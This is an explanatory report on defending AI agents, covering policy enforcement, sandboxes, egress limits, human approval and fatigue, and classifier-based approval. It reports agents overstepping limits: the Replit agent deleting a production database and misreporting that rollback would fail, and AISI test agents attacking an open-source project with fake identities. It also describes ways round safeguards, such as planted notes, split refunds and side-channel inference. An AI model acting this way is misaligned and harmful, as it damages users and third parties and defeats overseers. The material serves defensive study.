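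Millstone and colleagues' August 2026 evaluation of OBPE used newer models and measured more than attacks. The researchers ran 3,621 trials, in which four models from Anthropic and OpenAI did 71 tasks on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track projects and IT requests. They counted a failure if protected data reached the model, the answer contained an exact protected value, or a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, every agent had a prompt with six data-handling rules, and half of them also had OBPE.

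Failures fell from 57.6% of trials to 0.2%. With each family of similar tasks weighted equally, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points. The prompt alone had mostly changed what the agents said. Compared with having no rules, it cut exact disclosures in final answers from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, down from 55.1%.

OBPE also reduced the share of tasks that agents fulfilled, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Part of this drop is deliberate, because 12 of the 71 tasks included a request that the policy denied or deferred. The share of trials in which agents did useful work without a leak or forbidden change rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. But only five tasks involved calls that the policy should have passed unchanged, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work. The researchers work at Redpanda Data, which has its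 own production version of the system.

Some information still got past the boundary. In four trials, the agent worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another, it searched on a hidden field and inferred its contents from the number of matching records. Tracking where arguments came from would not reliably prevent this, because the agent never copied the protected value.

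The rules can also be wrong. When Yu and colleagues had a language model turn written policies into rules, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two needed for authentication. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for a simulated airline and 13% for a simulated shop. With the remaining rules in force, the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The 66.3% figure is based on a strict reading of when the agent must ask for confirmation; a looser reading gives 36.8%.

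### Sandboxes and separate environments

A sandbox can isolate running code from files and other programs, and limit how much memory and processing power it uses. This matters most for agents that write and run their own code, since nobody can list in advance everything such code might do. OWASP recommends running tools in isolated containers with no access to sensitive system resources, and resetting or destroying the sandbox after each execution. Otherwise, an attacker could use one execution to leave behind a script that steals data during the next.

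The shop's three tools do not run code written by the model, so a sandbox would add little protection. It also could not undo a bad refund, because a refund takes effect in the payment system, outside the sandbox.

The Replit incident shows why an agent's working environment also needs to be separate from the systems customers depend on. Fortune (2025) quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible. The user, Jason Lemkin, recovered the data manually, although the agent had told him a rollback would not work. Replit then began automatically separating development and production databases, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not touch live code.

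### Egress control

Egress control limits where on the network an agent or its tools can send data. It is separate from sandboxing because a sandbox can protect the computer it runs on while still allowing internet access. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows the difference.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the reviewer. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

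None of the agents escaped the sandbox or tried to. AISI had given them internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The results show that a sandbox can work as intended while an agent inside it does things its operators never wanted, but because of these conditions they do not show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. The software developer Simon Willison was most surprised that AISI had run the agents without any network sandboxing.

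AISI now plans finer network controls for these tests and will require a reason for any internet access. An allowlist of destinations would probably have blocked the Tor anonymity network and the file-transfer service that the agent used. It might not have blocked the attempt on the open-source project, because that took place on GitHub, where agents have good reasons to download software. Blocking that attempt would take a rule that lets an agent download from GitHub but not post there. Similarly, an egress rule at the shop would have to allow the shop's own mail server, so it could not stop `send_email` from writing to the wrong person.

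In 2026, isolation itself also failed in incidents that *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) contrasts with AISI's.

### What a small developer can manage

By its developer's count, Velida's agent fully meets five of OWASP's eight guidelines and partly meets the other three, which suggests that one person can put much of this into practice, at least for an agent with modest powers. As a simple egress control, its tools can contact only one web address, which the program sets at startup. The list of tools is part of the program's code, so an attacker cannot add one while the agent runs. Velida considered a full sandbox excessive because the agent never runs code of its own.

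The count is somewhat too high. The program has no central check, so each tool checks its own arguments, which works only if the developer remembers to write the checks every time. It also has no budget. Instead, it stores recent answers so that repeating a call uses almost no resources, but an attacker can get around this by changing the dates in each request.

The job was much easier because all the tools were read-only. A hijacked agent could expose health records or run up a bill, but it could not change or delete anything, so Velida had no destructive actions for a person to approve. Failed calls were also simple to handle, because the program can retry a read up to three times without side effects. The shop could do the same with `read_order`, but if it automatically retried `issue_refund` after a lost connection, it might pay the customer twice unless the payment system recognised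 the repeated request.

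## Human approval of high-impact actions

With human approval, the program around the agent holds a specific action until a person accepts or refuses it. An enforcement point can compare a refund with the price of an order, but it cannot check whether the kettle being refunded is broken. A member of staff can ask for a photograph before deciding.

The person approves one call with specific arguments, such as a $40 refund on order 1182 (the shop's figures are illustrative). If the agent then changes the amount, it has to ask again. A general instruction such as "sort out this complaint" does not count as approval, and neither does a click on "don't ask again", because the person has not seen the actions that follow.

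Approval also differs from monitoring, in which someone watches the agent work and can stop it. The payment system may pay a $400 refund before the person watching can react. With review afterwards, staff find the refund in the log the next morning and have to ask for the money back. Monitoring and later review take less effort than approval and are often good enough for actions that the shop can easily undo.

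### When OWASP asks for approval

OWASP asks for human confirmation of "high-impact or destructive actions (delete, transfer, publish)" in its ASI02 guidance, as quoted by Velida. In *Threats and Mitigations*, it asks for human approval of financial, medical and administrative functions, and of AI-written code that would run with elevated privileges. The ASI02 examples are defined by an action's effect, but finance, medicine and administration are fields of work. Taken literally, a rule based on those fields would require approval even for an agent to look up a bank balance.

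OWASP also recommends showing the person a plan or a "dry-run diff" (a list of the changes an action would make) before they decide. For the shop, this could show order 1182, one kettle, $40 paid, no earlier refunds and a proposed refund of $400. Seeing both amounts gives the person a good chance of spotting the problem. They would have nothing to check if the prompt contained only a request to allow `issue_refund`.

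### Sorting actions by impact

The impact of an action depends mainly on whether anyone can reverse it, how much value it puts at risk and how many people or systems it reaches. Mistral, a French AI company, uses a simpler test for its agent in *Safety and approvals*. Tools that only read data are usually safe to authorise in advance, while those that create, update, delete, send or post should stay on manual approval until the user trusts the connection. This test is easy to apply, but it puts a $5 refund in the same class as a $5,000 one. It also treats reading as low-risk, although an agent has to read private data before it can leak it.

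Lecture slides from UT Austin sort actions more finely, by consequence and reversibility. An agent may read files and edit its own working copy automatically. A shared draft calls for a notification. An email, a student's grade or a software release needs a person to approve the exact action, and deleting data needs two people or an emergency procedure. Under this scheme, the shop's staff would have to approve every refund confirmation, because each one is an email. Adding value and reach avoids that:

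| Action | Can the shop reverse it? | Value at risk | Reach | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's own order | Nothing to reverse | Low | One customer | Nobody |
| Email a refund confirmation | No | Low | One customer | Nobody |
| Refund $40 | Only by asking for the money back | Low | One customer | Nobody |
| Refund $400 | Only by asking for the money back | High | One customer | One member of staff |
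| Email an offer to 20,000 customers | No | High | Every customer | Two members of staff |

An attacker can get around this table with many small refunds. If the shop requires approval for refunds above $100, an attacker can take $720 in eight refunds of $90 without staff seeing any of them. As with refund caps, the remedy is a running total. If the shop also requires approval once a customer's refunds pass $100 in a month, the second $90 refund needs a person's approval.

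An attacker with eight accounts can avoid that rule too, and then only a total across all customers will trigger a review. The refund that triggers it may look ordinary, so the reviewer also needs to see the earlier refunds and anything they share, such as a delivery address or the wording of a note.

OWASP describes a related attack in which a rogue agent routes a fraudulent transaction through several less privileged agents, splitting the approvals to avoid a manual check. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation and name the lack of limits on such accumulated effects as one of the two main unresolved gaps.

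### Approval fatigue

People who approve hundreds of requests a day tend to stop reading them. OWASP lists this as threat T10, "Overwhelming Human in the Loop". In one of its scenarios, an attacker uses excessive tasks, artificial time pressure and complex decisions to wear reviewers down until they approve in a rush. Ordinary volume can have the same effect without an attacker. Suppose the shop receives 400 refund requests a day and a member of staff spends 30 seconds on each:

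400 × 30 seconds = 12,000 seconds = 3 hours 20 minutes

That is nearly half a working day, and it gives the reviewer time to do little more than compare two numbers for each request. If the reviewer spent two minutes on each one, reading the complaint and looking at a photograph, the same 400 requests would take 13 hours 20 minutes, more than one person can do in a day.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users accept 93% of such prompts according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates do not prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user would accept them too. Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they look at plans more critically. But people may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach,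 which is less often a reason to refuse a single command.

Anthropic tested people's attention to permission prompts in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

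Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its agent can work with fewer interruptions. The testers also weren't risking their own code, so people guarding their own systems may do better. The decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, but it could partly be because testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

The 17% is in some ways more worrying than the 5%, because even fairly fresh reviewers missed about five dangerous commands in six. Fewer prompts would probably not be enough to make people notice them. The shop's staff might do much better if the preview shows both amounts, since a $400 refund on a $40 kettle is easier to recognise than a dangerous command.

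### When the reviewer sees a false description

An attentive reviewer can still approve a harmful action if its description is wrong. If the shop's agent writes its own approval requests, it might describe the $400 refund as "agreed by the store manager" after reading the planted note, and staff would have some reason to accept it. In a similar scenario from OWASP, an attacker makes an office assistant replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's own. The user trusts the assistant and pays the attacker.

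OWASP's advice is not entirely consistent on whether reviewers should see model-written explanations. Playbook 5, on human oversight, recommends "AI-assisted explanation summaries" so that reviewers can decide faster. But the guidance on ASI09, the risk that people trust an agent too much, calls for a plain-language risk summary, "not model-generated rationales". Velida, in *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents*, explains that a model might rationalise its own errors. For approvals, the ASI09 advice is safer. A model's summary could still help with a long complaint, as long as the reviewer sees the amount and the recipient separately.

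The best solution is for code outside the model to build the preview from the actual call. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, supports this for agents built on its Bedrock service. The agent pauses, and the application receives the function's name and parameter values to show the user for approval. In the shop, the code would take the order number and amount from the paused call, look up the price and any earlier refunds in the order database, and display them all. If the staff member approves, the code would run exactly that call.

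A preview shows the reviewer what the agent is about to do, but not whether the customer's story is true. An accurate preview can also be hard to use. The preview of an email is its full text, which may take longer than 30 seconds to read. The preview of a long script is code that many reviewers could not follow, so a list of the files it would change is more helpful. The code that produces this list must not make the changes itself, so the ASI09 guidance says to block network and state-changing calls during a preview.

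### Asking people less often

In Playbook 5, OWASP recommends automating low-risk approvals and reserving human review for high-impact tasks. It also recommends ranking the queue by risk, limiting the number of requests and spreading the work among reviewers. If one in ten of the shop's 400 daily refund requests is above the $100 threshold, staff have 40 to approve, which takes 80 minutes at two minutes each. The agent pays the other 360 without anyone checking them first. Requests over the review limit should wait, because if they went through unreviewed, an attacker could fill the queue to get a bad refund paid.

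Users can easily automate too many of their own approvals. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

A sandbox reduces permission prompts by making more actions safe enough to run without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports 84% fewer prompts in the company's internal use. That saves a lot of attention, but the figure doesn't measure harmful actions. Network access can still allow leaks, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with write access to a project can still change the code. Someone also has to configure the sandbox for each new capability. The shop would avoid almost no prompts, since a sandbox does not contain the effects of its refunds.

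Another option is to have a second model approve or block actions. In August 2026, Anthropic made this approach, called "auto mode", the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Read-only tools and edits inside the project run without a check. For most other actions, the second model quickly classifies the action as safe or dangerous, and reasons at length only about those it would block. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

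The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, much as a preview built from the call protects a human reviewer. Anthropic has published these error rates:

| Test | Size | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 calls | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
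| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 actions | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 attempts | 5.7% missed |
| The dangerous commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 commands | 11% missed |

The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls but missed only 6.6% of the 52 real dangerous actions. Adding the longer reasoning corrected most of the wrongful blocks but let more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate represents about nine of only 52 cases, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

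In the tester study, the classifier did far better than people. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that it allowed. Evidence from real use supports this result but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have been doing different kinds of work.

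Anthropic also commissioned tests of how well auto mode withstands attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without permission checks, so this test shows little about the classifier. OpenAI's comparable mode made a bigger difference in the same tests, reducing the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

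Using a second model to approve actions in place of a careful person means losing that person's judgement. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually checks every action, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

Its design would also need to change before the shop could use it. Claude Code's classifier relies on the user's messages to determine what the agent is authorised to do, which makes sense when developers direct an agent on their own projects. In the shop, the user is the customer who wants the money, so a second model would have to check each refund against the shop's records instead.
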